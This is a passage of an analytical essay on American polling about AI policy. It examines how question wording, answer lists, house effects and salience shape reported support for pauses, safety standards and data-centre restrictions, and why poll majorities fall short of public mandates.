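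Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey about a different pause. The firm surveyed 1,509 adults on its own account from July 30 to August 4, 2025. It told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause, "until stronger regulations are in place", on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Sixty-seven percent were in favour, 36 percent of them strongly, while 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure.

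The questions differ too much for the 16-point rise from the 51 percent of 2023 to show that support grew. The later question gave no opposing view and limited the pause to systems that sound more alarming than "some kinds of AI". Its condition also allowed people who mainly wanted regulation to support a pause as a way of getting it. YouGov's one-sided question is a better comparison. Among people who took a side, 80 percent supported Verasight's pause, compared with 76 and 84 percent the two times YouGov asked about the letter. These polls therefore give little reason to think that opinion moved between 2023 and 2025.

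### A list of options in the Quinnipiac poll

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, asked about safety standards and about the pace of development in the same national poll. It interviewed 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 2026, with the university's schools of computing and business as partners. The margin of error is 3.5 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 780 people would have. The results come from the Quinnipiac University Poll and, for the question about innovation, from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026):

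- 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems.
- 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.
- 81 percent thought that safety should come before innovation.
- 47 percent thought that AI companies should slow down, and 30 percent that they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". These were two of four options, and the remaining 23 percent chose one of the others or gave no answer.

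The same people answered all these questions over the same four days, so neither the sample nor the date can explain why 86 percent supported safety standards and 30 percent chose to stop AI development. The policies are different, because a company can meet safety standards and keep developing AI. At least 56 percent of adults (86 − 30) supported the standards without choosing a stop. At least 63 percent (86 + 77 − 100) supported the standards and chose either slowing or stopping.

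Journalists can describe the last result in ways that sound contradictory. A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal reported that nearly eight in ten favoured "slowing or stopping AI development altogether", although the stop applied only to powerful systems and only until someone had evaluated their safety. CBS News reported in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, about its own September 2026 poll, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's numbers would support either description.

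### Why a list splits a majority

Suppose people have a preferred speed for AI development and choose the option closest to it. On a scale from 0 (as fast as possible) to 10 (a complete stop), the present pace might be 2 and slowing down 6. People choosing between a stop and the present pace will pick the stop if their preference is above 6, the midpoint between 2 and 10. If they can also choose slowing down, they will pick the stop only if their preference is above 8, the midpoint between 6 and 10.

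| Preferred point on the scale | Stop or carry on? | Slow down or carry on? | Stop, slow down or carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| 4 to 6 | Carry on | Slow down | Slow down |
| 6 to 8 | Stop | Slow down | Slow down |
| 8 to 10 | Stop | Slow down | Stop |

A yes/no question about a stop works much like the first choice, since "no" suggests carrying on as before. Everyone above 6 says yes, including people who would prefer a milder policy. In the list, those between 6 and 8 choose "slow down" instead. Those above 8 choose the stop, though they would also say yes to slowing down if asked about it separately. Both policies therefore look less popular in the list than in separate yes/no questions.

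If Quinnipiac's respondents followed this model, the 47 percent who chose slowing down would lie between 4 and 8, and the yes/no result for a stop would depend on how many of them were above 6. Support would be 30 percent if none were, about 54 percent if half were, and 77 percent if all were. To match Verasight's 67 percent, about four-fifths of them would have to prefer a halt over the present pace. This comparison is only illustrative, because the two polls were more than a year apart and "temporary pause" sounds milder than "stop".

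The model also predicts that when slowing down is the only cautious option, it should attract the people who want a stop. Axios's *Americans to business* (2025) reports a two-option question of this kind from the Axios Harris 100 poll. Seventy-seven percent wanted companies to go slowly and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23 percent preferred speed, even if it led to some mistakes. Quinnipiac's two cautious options also add up to 77 percent. This pattern fits the prediction, though the exact match is luck, since Axios's slow option was also described as a way to get things right.

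Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment shows the difference between accepting a policy and preferring it, because people both rated proposals and chose between them. Proposals that put safety first won more often, but even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the seven-point rating scale. A pollster who asked only about support for an innovation-first proposal would probably have found it popular without learning that people preferred the safety-first one.

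A list is not necessarily more accurate than a yes/no question, because some people's views don't fit on a single scale. A person might think that slowing down is useless because competitors would catch up, yet support a complete stop that applied to everyone. People without an opinion may also choose a middle option because it sounds reasonable, which could have added to the 47 percent.

The list makes it easier to find the position that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Slowing down would probably beat a stop, because most of the 23 percent who chose neither would presumably prefer slowing down. It would also beat carrying on, because people who want a stop would vote to slow down. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, mandatory standards likewise came out ahead of both a ban and no regulation.

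### Randomised and confounded comparisons

Most comparisons between published polls on AI are confounded, meaning that two or more things change together, so nobody can tell which of them changed the result. More recent experiments on attitudes to AI policy avoid this, but they tend to vary the information people receive instead of the question format.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each respondent was randomly assigned to read either nothing or one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of automation and AI. Everyone then answered the same question about whether politicians should intervene. Of those who read nothing, 64 percent said yes. An optimistic statement promising higher productivity and new jobs lowered this share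 by 2.6 points, and a pessimistic one about declining jobs and working conditions raised it by 6.7 points.

The balanced statement raised support by 4.0 points, even though it combined the possible benefits and harms. Perhaps many people had not thought about the harms before, or a politician's speech on the subject made them think that politicians should act. Either way, adding both sides of an argument to a question can change people's answers. YouGov's version with both sides also got three points more support than its shortest version, although that gap could be chance.

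Demand for intervention also didn't consistently translate into support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. They may also have increased support for regulation and education, but the evidence was weaker. Battiston and colleagues cite a related 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their own occupations. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for redistribution.

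The table groups the comparisons by whether respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question. The gap is the difference in support, except for TechNet's November 2025 poll, where it is the difference in disagreement.

| Comparison | What differed | Random assignment? | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, with and without the letter | Wording | Yes | 4 |
| TechNet, "individual states" or "large states like California or Texas" | Wording | Apparently | 6 |
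| Battiston and colleagues, optimistic or pessimistic statement | Text before the question | Yes | 9 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, safety or innovation first | The policy | Yes | 12 |
| YouGov, April 3 and April 7–11, same wording | Date, population, earlier questions | No | 8 |
| YouGov with both sides, and Rethink Priorities | Wording, answer options, panel, date | No | 9 |
| Rethink Priorities and Verasight | Wording, answer options, type of pause, panel, two years | No | 16 |
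| Verasight's pause and Quinnipiac's stop | Answer options, wording, sample, 14 months | No | 37 |
| Quinnipiac's standards and Quinnipiac's stop | The policy, answer options | No, but the same people answered both | 56 |

The randomised gaps are smaller, but format may still matter, because none of the randomised comparisons in the table gave one group a yes/no question and another group a list. That change seems to affect support for a pause the most. YouGov added a sentence or two to a question but kept the same answer options, and TechNet replaced two words with six.

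Such an experiment would also need few respondents. Telling 50 percent support from 30 takes only about 90 people per version, by the same formula that gives 1,530 for telling 60 percent from 55. Quinnipiac could have asked a random half of its sample whether they supported or opposed stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and given the other half the four options. The difference between the two halves would have measured how much of the support for a stop depends on leaving out the option to slow down.

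## Do independent polling firms agree with each other?

Independent pollsters agree closely when they ask Americans how fast AI is advancing. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63 percent thought it was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A YouGov poll for the Economist that ended on June 1 found 65 percent (YouGov, 2026), and an AP-NORC poll in late September found 64 percent (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

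"Independent" here means only that the pollster, or the organisation paying it, does not campaign on AI policy. Independent polls on regulation also find majorities, though the figures vary more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its question about government regulation in the summer, and 68 percent thought the government had done too little, up from 65 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Rasmussen Reports, which pays for its own polls, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that 64 percent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI. The Harvard Center for American Political Studies and the Harris polling firms found 74 percent support for regulation by a bipartisan agency, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

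Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked about AI twice in the autumn. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports the September results, and *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports the early October results. In the table, quotation marks show the pollster's exact words, and the other questions are paraphrased.

| Poll, 2026 dates | Sample | Question | Answers (percent) |
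|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults, probability-based panel | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | Too quickly 63; about the right pace 19; too slowly 2; not sure 16 |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | Adult citizens, opt-in panel | Speed at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 65; about the right pace 22; too slowly 1 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel | Speed at which AI technology in the U.S. is developing | Too quickly 64; about right 27; too slowly 8 |
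| CBS News, published September 18 | American adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 17–20 | 1,277 adults, online | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55; bad 13; not sure or no answer 32 |
| Annenberg, February 17–March 20 | 1,330 adult citizens, probability-based panel | Has government regulation of AI been too little, too much or about right? | Too little 65; about right 26; too much 8 |
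| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults, probability-based panel | Same question | Too little 68; about right 22; too much 8 |
| Rasmussen, September 16–17 and 20 | 1,074 likely voters, telephone and online | Does the government need to regulate AI, or stay out of the way and let the free market decide? | Regulate 64; free market 26; not sure 10 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 30–October 5 | Registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | In favour: 80 of Democrats, 61 of Republicans |
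| Harvard CAPS/Harris, published October 2 | Voters | Regulation of AI by a bipartisan government agency | In favour 74 |

Annenberg and Reuters/Ipsos agree closely on how the parties divide. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Three months later, Reuters/Ipsos found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter rules, although the wording and the population were different.

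Harvard CAPS/Harris probably got the highest figure because its question combined regulation with an agency and described the agency as bipartisan, a word many voters like. Someone who wants regulation but no new bureaucracy might have opposed the proposal, and someone indifferent to AI but tired of partisan conflict might have supported it.

The list also contains fewer separate firms than it seems to, because CBS News and the Economist both rely on YouGov. CBS News/YouGov (2026) interviewed 2,064 adults about AI on May 13–15. If YouGov's panel misrepresents the public, both sets of results could share the error.

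### Similar headlines, different answers

The firms' results on the speed of AI agree less closely beyond the headline figure. Pew offered a "not sure" option, and 16 percent chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 percent of Pew's respondents and 74 percent of YouGov's thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with 65 percent of AP-NORC's.

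People with no firm view could explain the gap. If they choose "about right" as a safe answer when "not sure" isn't offered, that share would rise without much change in "too quickly". But for Pew's figures to match AP-NORC's, only about 1 of the 16 percentage points of unsure respondents could have chosen "too quickly", which seems too few. If unsure respondents had divided like everyone else, Pew would have reported 75 percent for "too quickly".

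Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. AP-NORC interviewed people seven months after Pew, after President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown. In its poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. YouGov had found 71 and 66 percent in late spring, a gap of five points. Republicans may have followed Trump since then, or the two organisations may reach different Republicans. The overall figures aren't enough to tell which, because a rise in one party can hide a fall in the other.

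Two March polls also show the effect of a middle option. Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74 percent said no while 13 percent said yes (Quinnipiac, 2026). Annenberg offered the middle option "about the right amount", and 26 percent chose it.

### Separating house effects, wording effects and real change

A house effect is a consistent difference between polling firms that comes from their samples, weighting and usual question formats. AP-NORC and YouGov, for example, build their samples differently. AP-NORC (2026) recruited its July respondents at random, then weighted them by age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. YouGov (2026) chose respondents for the July 25–27 Economist poll from a panel of volunteers, using a random sample from the government's 2019 American Community Survey as a model.

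A published result can be thought of as a sum:

result = opinion at the time + wording effect + house effect + chance

When two firms publish different results, the gap between them contains a difference in each of the four terms. Researchers can isolate a term only by holding the others constant:

- If two firms use the same wording on the same dates, a gap beyond chance is a house effect.
- If one firm runs a split-ballot experiment, the gap between the groups is a wording effect.
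- If one firm repeats the same question later and hasn't changed its methods, the gap is real change.

Suppose firm A gets 70 percent with a strongly worded question and 62 percent with a neutral one, while firm B gets 66 and 58 percent on the same dates. The strong wording adds eight points, and the firms differ by four points on the same question, which is called a house effect. If A publishes only its 70 percent and B only its 58, readers see a 12-point gap and can't tell how much of it comes from the wording and how much from the firm. Most comparisons between AI polls have this problem because each firm asks its own question. Even all four results wouldn't show which firm is closer to the truth.

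Some firms also do not treat every question the same way, so a house effect on one topic need not carry over to the next. In YouGov's late-spring poll, for example, 60 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities and 24 percent were in favour. A few weeks later Annenberg, which offered a neutral option, found 61 percent opposed and 14 percent in favour. The two firms seem to agree on the level of opposition.

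YouGov and Annenberg disagree about young people. YouGov found that adults under 30 were the most favourable age group, with 32 percent in support and 50 percent opposed. Annenberg's summer survey found that they were the least favourable, with 8 percent in support and 70 percent opposed. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people in that group, but chance could explain only a small part of the 24-point difference in support. Timing can't explain it either, since Annenberg's spring survey found just 10 percent of under-30s in favour.

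The neutral option drew away some supporters, but it doesn't explain why the order of the age groups reversed. A house effect is a more likely explanation, since Pew's earlier comparison found opt-in samples especially inaccurate for young adults. A journalist writing about young voters' views on data centres could support opposite stories with two reputable polls.

YouGov's own results also vary. In its May 9–11 poll, 71 percent of those asked a "similar question" thought AI was moving too fast, six points higher than in its poll three weeks later. If each poll had about 1,500 respondents, as the Economist polls often do, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three or four points. Either the wording mattered or opinion moved quickly. The gap is larger than the two-point range across YouGov, Pew and AP-NORC, so the closeness of those three results is partly luck.

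### The same people, four months later

Annenberg has the best evidence on real change because it interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer. The questions and the firm were the same, so wording and house effects cancel out. Among these people, opposition to data centres in their own areas rose by 12.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Comparing the two full samples gives nearly the same rise, 11.8 points, but a wider interval (6.9 to 16.6). Tracking the same people is more precise because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

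Taking the first survey might have made some people pay more attention to data centres, but that is unlikely to explain a change this large. The survey apparently did not produce a similar jump on other questions. Among the same people, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1, so the true change could be zero.

Rasmussen also reported a three-point rise, from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in September, with a three-point margin of error on each survey. Neither rise is convincing alone, but together they make a small real increase somewhat more likely.

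Annenberg also found that individuals' spring and summer answers correlated at 0.55 on data centres and 0.64 on whether AI will be good or bad for the country. Those correlations are higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that led Converse to suspect nonattitudes, although his interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's only four months. Opinions on AI seem to be neither random nor fully settled. Many people changed their answers about AI's effect on the country, even though the share expecting a negative effect fell only from 42 to 39 percent.

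### What people mean by "AI"

Two 2025 polls gave different pictures of how Americans view AI as a whole. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Americans were almost evenly divided, with 42 percent agreeing and 41 percent disagreeing. In June, Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. Fifty percent were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned and 38 percent felt both equally, according to a later Pew Research Center summary.

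The Ipsos and Pew questions differ in nearly every respect. Ipsos named products that people may have chosen to use, while Pew's phrase "increased use" can suggest something spreading whether people want it or not. Ipsos asked for a judgement about benefits, and Pew asked about feelings. Ipsos also used an agree/disagree statement, so acquiescence may have raised its favourable figure, while Pew offered a middle answer, which more than a third of its respondents chose.

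Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, matched to the census, on October 30, 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* An AI interviewer then asked them what they were picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had something futuristic in mind.

Answers differed more by whether people were thinking about themselves or society. Among those who considered only how AI affected individuals, 62 percent agreed with the statement and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or the loss of privacy, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

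This evidence is suggestive but weaker than Second Raven makes it sound. Second Raven did not randomly assign people to think about themselves or society. The interview also came after the question, so some people who already disliked AI may have mentioned society to explain their answer, rather than disliking AI because they were thinking about society.

Second Raven's replication also failed to reproduce the Ipsos result. It found 50 percent agreeing with the statement and 20 percent disagreeing, a 30-point lead, whereas Ipsos had found an even split with twice as much disagreement. Second Raven nevertheless describes its result as familiar. The answer options or the sample may explain the difference. Second Raven also uses the finding to promote its own method, AI-assisted interviews.

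Other polls, however, fit the general idea. The table covers questions on whether AI is good or bad overall, and its last column leaves out people who took neither side.

| Poll | What the question was about | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28, 2026 | Increased use of AI in daily life (excited or concerned) | 9 | 52 | 15 |
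| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9 | 39 | 19 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | AI's impact on society | 11 | 39 | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI's effects on the economy | 17 | 41 | 29 |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19, 2026 | AI's impact on the U.S. over ten years | 18 | 39 | 32 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 9–10, 2026 | "Programs like ChatGPT": good or bad for America | 39 | 39 | 50 |
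| Ipsos, 2025 | Products and services using AI | 42 | 41 | 51 |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI's impact on people's own lives | 37 | 35 | 51 |

The Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. The table lists questions about society or the economy at the top and questions about products or people's own lives at the bottom. The two YouGov rows are the most useful because the same respondents answered both questions. They were far more hopeful about their own lives than about the economy. But YouGov finds this pattern on many other subjects, so it probably reflects a general tendency for people to expect their own lives to go better than the country.

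A middle option can't fully explain the pattern, because Napolitan offered "neither good nor bad", which 12 percent chose, and still found an even split. But Gallup's middle answer was more popular, with 52 percent of respondents saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. No pollster has tested the effect of this wording by randomly asking some people about "AI" and others the same question about "programs like ChatGPT".

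Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the questionnaire for its February survey, asks people to name the first type of AI that comes to mind before asking for their opinions. Researchers could compare the views of those who named a chatbot with the views of those who named something else. The questionnaire also explains to owners of thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners that some of these devices use AI, so Pew evidently didn't expect people to have them in mind already.

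### Different trends over time

The choice of question also affects whether opinion appears to have changed. Gallup found that 40 percent thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. When Napolitan asked about programs like ChatGPT, the lead of "good" over "bad" grew from one point in June 2023 to 20 points in July 2025, then fell to zero in March 2026. Both series suggest that people warmed to AI and then cooled again.

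In Pew's series, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat, at 52 percent in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. The one large change came earlier, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when the share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023.

Comparing each firm with itself removes any constant house effect, so the disagreement must come from something else. Perhaps more people thought AI was useful in 2025 without feeling less uneasy about its spread, which would have changed the answers to Gallup's and Napolitan's questions but not Pew's. Each of these series leads to a different conclusion about whether Americans turned against AI in 2026. Reuters/Ipsos adds little, since the rise in its "negative" share from 36 to 39 percent between August and September could easily be chance.

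### Are advocacy groups' results higher?

If advocacy groups' polls exaggerate support, their figures should be consistently higher than those of independent pollsters on comparable questions. The next table compares five pairs of results. It shows the share of people who chose the sponsor's preferred answer among those who took a side, so that differences in "not sure" options matter less. The AI Policy Institute's figure in the third comparison comes from a poll of voters in battleground Senate races, and its other figures come from its June 2026 survey.

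| Question | Advocacy poll | Independent poll | Advocacy share | Independent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to regulate AI | AI Policy Institute: mandatory standards 78, no regulation 8 | Rasmussen: regulate 64, free market 26 | 91 | 71 |
| Safety or speed | AI Policy Institute: more safety review 69, helping companies develop AI quickly 19 | Reuters/Ipsos: develop AI safely 73, stay ahead of the world 23 | 78 | 76 |
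| Concern or excitement | AI Policy Institute: concerned 55, excited 19 | Pew, June 2026: more concerned 52, more excited 9 | 74 | 85 |
| Local data centres | AI Policy Institute: ban 57, allow with no AI rules 21 | Annenberg, summer: oppose 61, support 14 | 73 | 81 |
| National or state rules | TechNet, November 2025: single national policy 71, separate state policies 29 | Annenberg, spring: federal government should lead 52, states 15 | 71 | 78 |

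The advocacy result is higher in two comparisons and lower in three, with an average difference of about one point. This is evidence against the idea that these groups reach an unusually sympathetic public. But the pairs are only roughly comparable, and someone else might have chosen different ones. For example, TechNet's question contrasted a national policy with 50 state ones, while Annenberg asked only who should take the lead, so a person who wants federal leadership but doesn't want to block state laws could answer the two differently.

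The one large gap, on whether to regulate AI, seems to come from the alternative to regulation that each poll offered. Rasmussen's alternative, letting the free market decide, was more attractive than the institute's, "no regulation". When the institute's alternative was company-led standards, 72 percent of those who took a side chose the government, almost the same as Rasmussen's 71 percent.

Support for a pause was about the same in the Future of Life Institute's survey (64 percent) and Verasight's (67 percent). But both questions attached a condition that made a pause easier to accept, so the agreement may show only that advocates and commercial pollsters can write similarly attractive questions.

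Independent equivalents of the AI Policy Institute's agree/disagree statements are harder to find. The closest is an AP-NORC question on which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That share is close to the 84 percent who agreed with the institute's statement that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. But only 62 percent of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. If the polls reached similar publics, about a fifth of voters may have agreed with the institute's statement because they want the government to keep AI under human control, even though they aren't worried about losing that control.

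Independent pollsters' choice of questions also affects how much bipartisan agreement they find. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed battleground states and districts for Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) and found bipartisan support for most policies on every topic. The researchers had picked those questions because they had drawn bipartisan support in earlier national surveys. The surveys are a reasonable test of whether that agreement extends to competitive states, but they can't show how common it is across all the policies Congress might consider.

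## When does a poll majority amount to a public mandate?

A majority is more likely to be real when several independent pollsters find it, but that doesn't make it a public mandate. To claim a mandate is to say that the public has authorised a particular policy, so that officials who ignore it are defying the voters. Campaigners on both sides of AI policy cite polls to make that claim.

The classic criticism of mandate claims, political scientist Robert Dahl's *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), concerns elections. It opens with election night in 1980, when Vice President-elect George Bush called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, freedom and prosperity, among other things. Reagan had won just under 51 percent of the vote. Dahl argued that a ballot records whom a person chose but not why, and that every candidate comes with dozens of policies, so the result alone can't show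 that voters wanted any one of them. Following Stanley Kelley, who had studied how politicians interpret elections, Dahl held that a mandate would require a message specific enough to direct officials, stable opinions behind it and more than a bare majority.

Surveys can fill part of that gap because they can ask about one policy at a time. But people who answer a poll authorise nothing. They know that no law will pass or fail because of what they say, and they may never think about the subject again. To become a mandate, a poll majority therefore needs four more things:

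- a specific policy, described well enough that people know what they are approving
- support that holds when people hear the opposing arguments and the likely costs
- enough salience, meaning importance compared with other issues, to affect how people vote
- an act of authorisation, such as a referendum or the election of candidates who campaigned on the policy

### Claims that go further than the question

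Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Hardin (2026) quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute's campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The release also reports that 5 percent of the 2,000 adults in the institute's 2025 survey supported fast, unregulated development, and Tegmark's 95 percent includes all the other respondents.

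The other 95 percent includes people who disagree with one another. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is safe and controllable. If the 5 percent comes from the same question, another 31 percent took neither position. Judging by the survey's matching question about expert-level AI, some of them wanted something in between and others accepted development through normal business processes. People in the second group don't necessarily oppose a race, since companies normally compete.

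A technology company could use the same subtraction to argue the other side. Only 17 percent said that expert-level AI should never be developed, so the company could announce that 83 percent of Americans reject a ban. That would be just as misleading, because 40 of those 83 points come from people who want no such AI until it is proven safe. The institute's defensible figure is 64 percent.

The campaign's statement calls for a prohibition lasting until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. If a poll majority is enough, a company could probably meet the buy-in condition by wording a question favourably.

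A Newsweek headline after the November 2026 midterm elections also went further than the poll question justified. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports Brent Buchanan's account of a post-election survey by Cygnal, the Republican polling firm he founded. Cygnal had asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. As Buchanan described it, the question took a crackdown for granted. Some respondents may have chosen a target without wanting a crackdown at all.

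A September poll for a group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress, had a similar weakness. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters in the poll agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires, and "deciding the future of AI" could mean anything from a referendum to a boycott.

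### Five proposals with arguments on both sides

The University of Maryland's 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, which presented arguments on each side, comes much closer to supporting a claim of a public mandate. Besides the treaty on autonomous weapons, it covered five proposals for regulating AI within the United States. The Program for Public Consultation reported that support for all five was high and had hardly changed since the researchers' March 2024 survey.

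| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI programs may make decisions with a large effect on people's lives | 81 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 77 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Companies to disclose how they trained such programs, if the government asks | 72 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ban on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) in political advertisements | 84 | 80 | 83 | 78 |
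| Labels on all deepfakes that people share publicly | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |

The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took respondents through a demanding process. For the first proposal, they read which programs the rule would cover, what the tests would check, who would run them and what would happen to a program that failed. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. The opposing arguments included higher prices for consumers, lost innovation and a "whole pre-testing bureaucracy". The most persuasive opposing argument, that federal officials could insert their own political bias into the tests, convinced 69 percent. The most persuasive arguments in favour each convinced 84 percent, so at least 53 percent of respondents (84 + 69 − 100) found a strong argument on each side convincing.

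Next, respondents read the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy percent chose 6 or more, 15 percent chose 5 and 15 percent chose a lower score. They then said whether they favoured or opposed the proposal, and 79 percent were in favour. So at least 9 percent of respondents favoured a proposal they had just rated as tolerable at best. Among independents, 63 percent were in favour, but 52 percent had given it 6 or more.

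The survey has some weaknesses. Its respondents came from opt-in panels, and the final question offered only "favor" and "oppose". The argument in favour always came first, and the introduction compared tests for AI with tests for new drugs, which most people accept. Even so, the policy kept 79 percent support after five arguments against it, which is a harder test than almost any other in AI polling.

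The 79 percent support for testing AI programs reflects what Americans would probably think after 20 minutes of reading. But 31 percent of respondents had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, and members of Congress answer to voters who haven't done the reading. The tests would also apply to programs that decide on loans, jobs, benefits and medical claims. Campaigners can't cite the 79 percent as support for a pause on superhuman AI, which respondents weren't judging.

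### How much voters care

In polls that ask for the single most important issue, few respondents name AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, interviewed 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts on May 5–14 for its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). One percent named AI as the top priority for Congress, and 2 percent put it first or second. Sixteen percent chose inflation and the cost of living, the most common answer. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports that 1 percent of 1,012 likely voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3 percent put it second. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last of 13 issues.

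The November election produced some similar figures and some much higher ones. Most come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review by a pollster who tracked the local votes on data centres. The figure from NBC's October poll comes from *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

| Poll, 2026 | What people were asked about | How they answered | Result (percent) |
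|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | AI as the top priority for Congress | Chose one of 23 issues | 1 |
| Echelon Insights, June | AI as the country's biggest issue | Chose one of 16 issues | 1 |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove their vote | Apparently chose from a list | 1 |
| NBC, October | AI data centres as the country's most important issue | Chose one issue | 3 |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centres as the most important issue in their vote | Chose one of 15 issues | 3 |
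| AP Voter Poll, election | AI data centres as "crucial" | Rated the issue | About 25 |
| TrueDot, late October, half the sample | Candidates' positions on data centres | Said whether these influenced their vote at all, then how much | 33 |
| NBC exit poll, election | AI data centres as a "crucial" or "major" factor | Rated the issue | 56 |
| TrueDot, late October, other half | Candidates' positions on data centres | Said how much these influenced their vote | 57 (a lot or some) |

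OpenAI paid TrueDot for a poll of 1,952 registered voters that included a split-ballot experiment. When asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres mattered, 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". When people could first say that the positions hadn't influenced them at all, only 33 percent said that they had. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. "How much" implies that there was some influence, and people who hadn't thought about it seem to have accepted that, much as people tend to agree with an agree/disagree statement. The 24-point effect is twice the largest that randomised experiments on support for AI policy found in the polls described so far.

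In the exit poll Reason read as proof that 2026 was a "data center election", 56 percent of respondents called data centers a crucial or major factor. But 90 percent said the same of government corruption, 89 percent of the cost of living, 74 percent of the war in Iran and 73 percent of immigration enforcement. When people rate each issue separately, they rate nearly all of them as important, so 56 percent is a low score.

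An opponent of regulation who concluded from the 1 percent results that 99 percent of voters don't care about AI would be making Tegmark's mistake in reverse. In Navigator Research's poll, gun violence got 0 percent, and abortion, education and taxes got 1 percent each, yet all four issues have decided many votes. A question that allows only one answer measures what people put first, and most people in 2026 put prices, corruption or democracy first.

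Perhaps the most useful figure comes from a TrueDot question about what Washington should prioritise in 2027. Ten percent of respondents chose data centres, compared with 38 percent for the economy and 27 percent for grocery prices. That is enough support for some politicians to take up the issue, but most voters would not punish those who don't.

### A ban that lost its supporters

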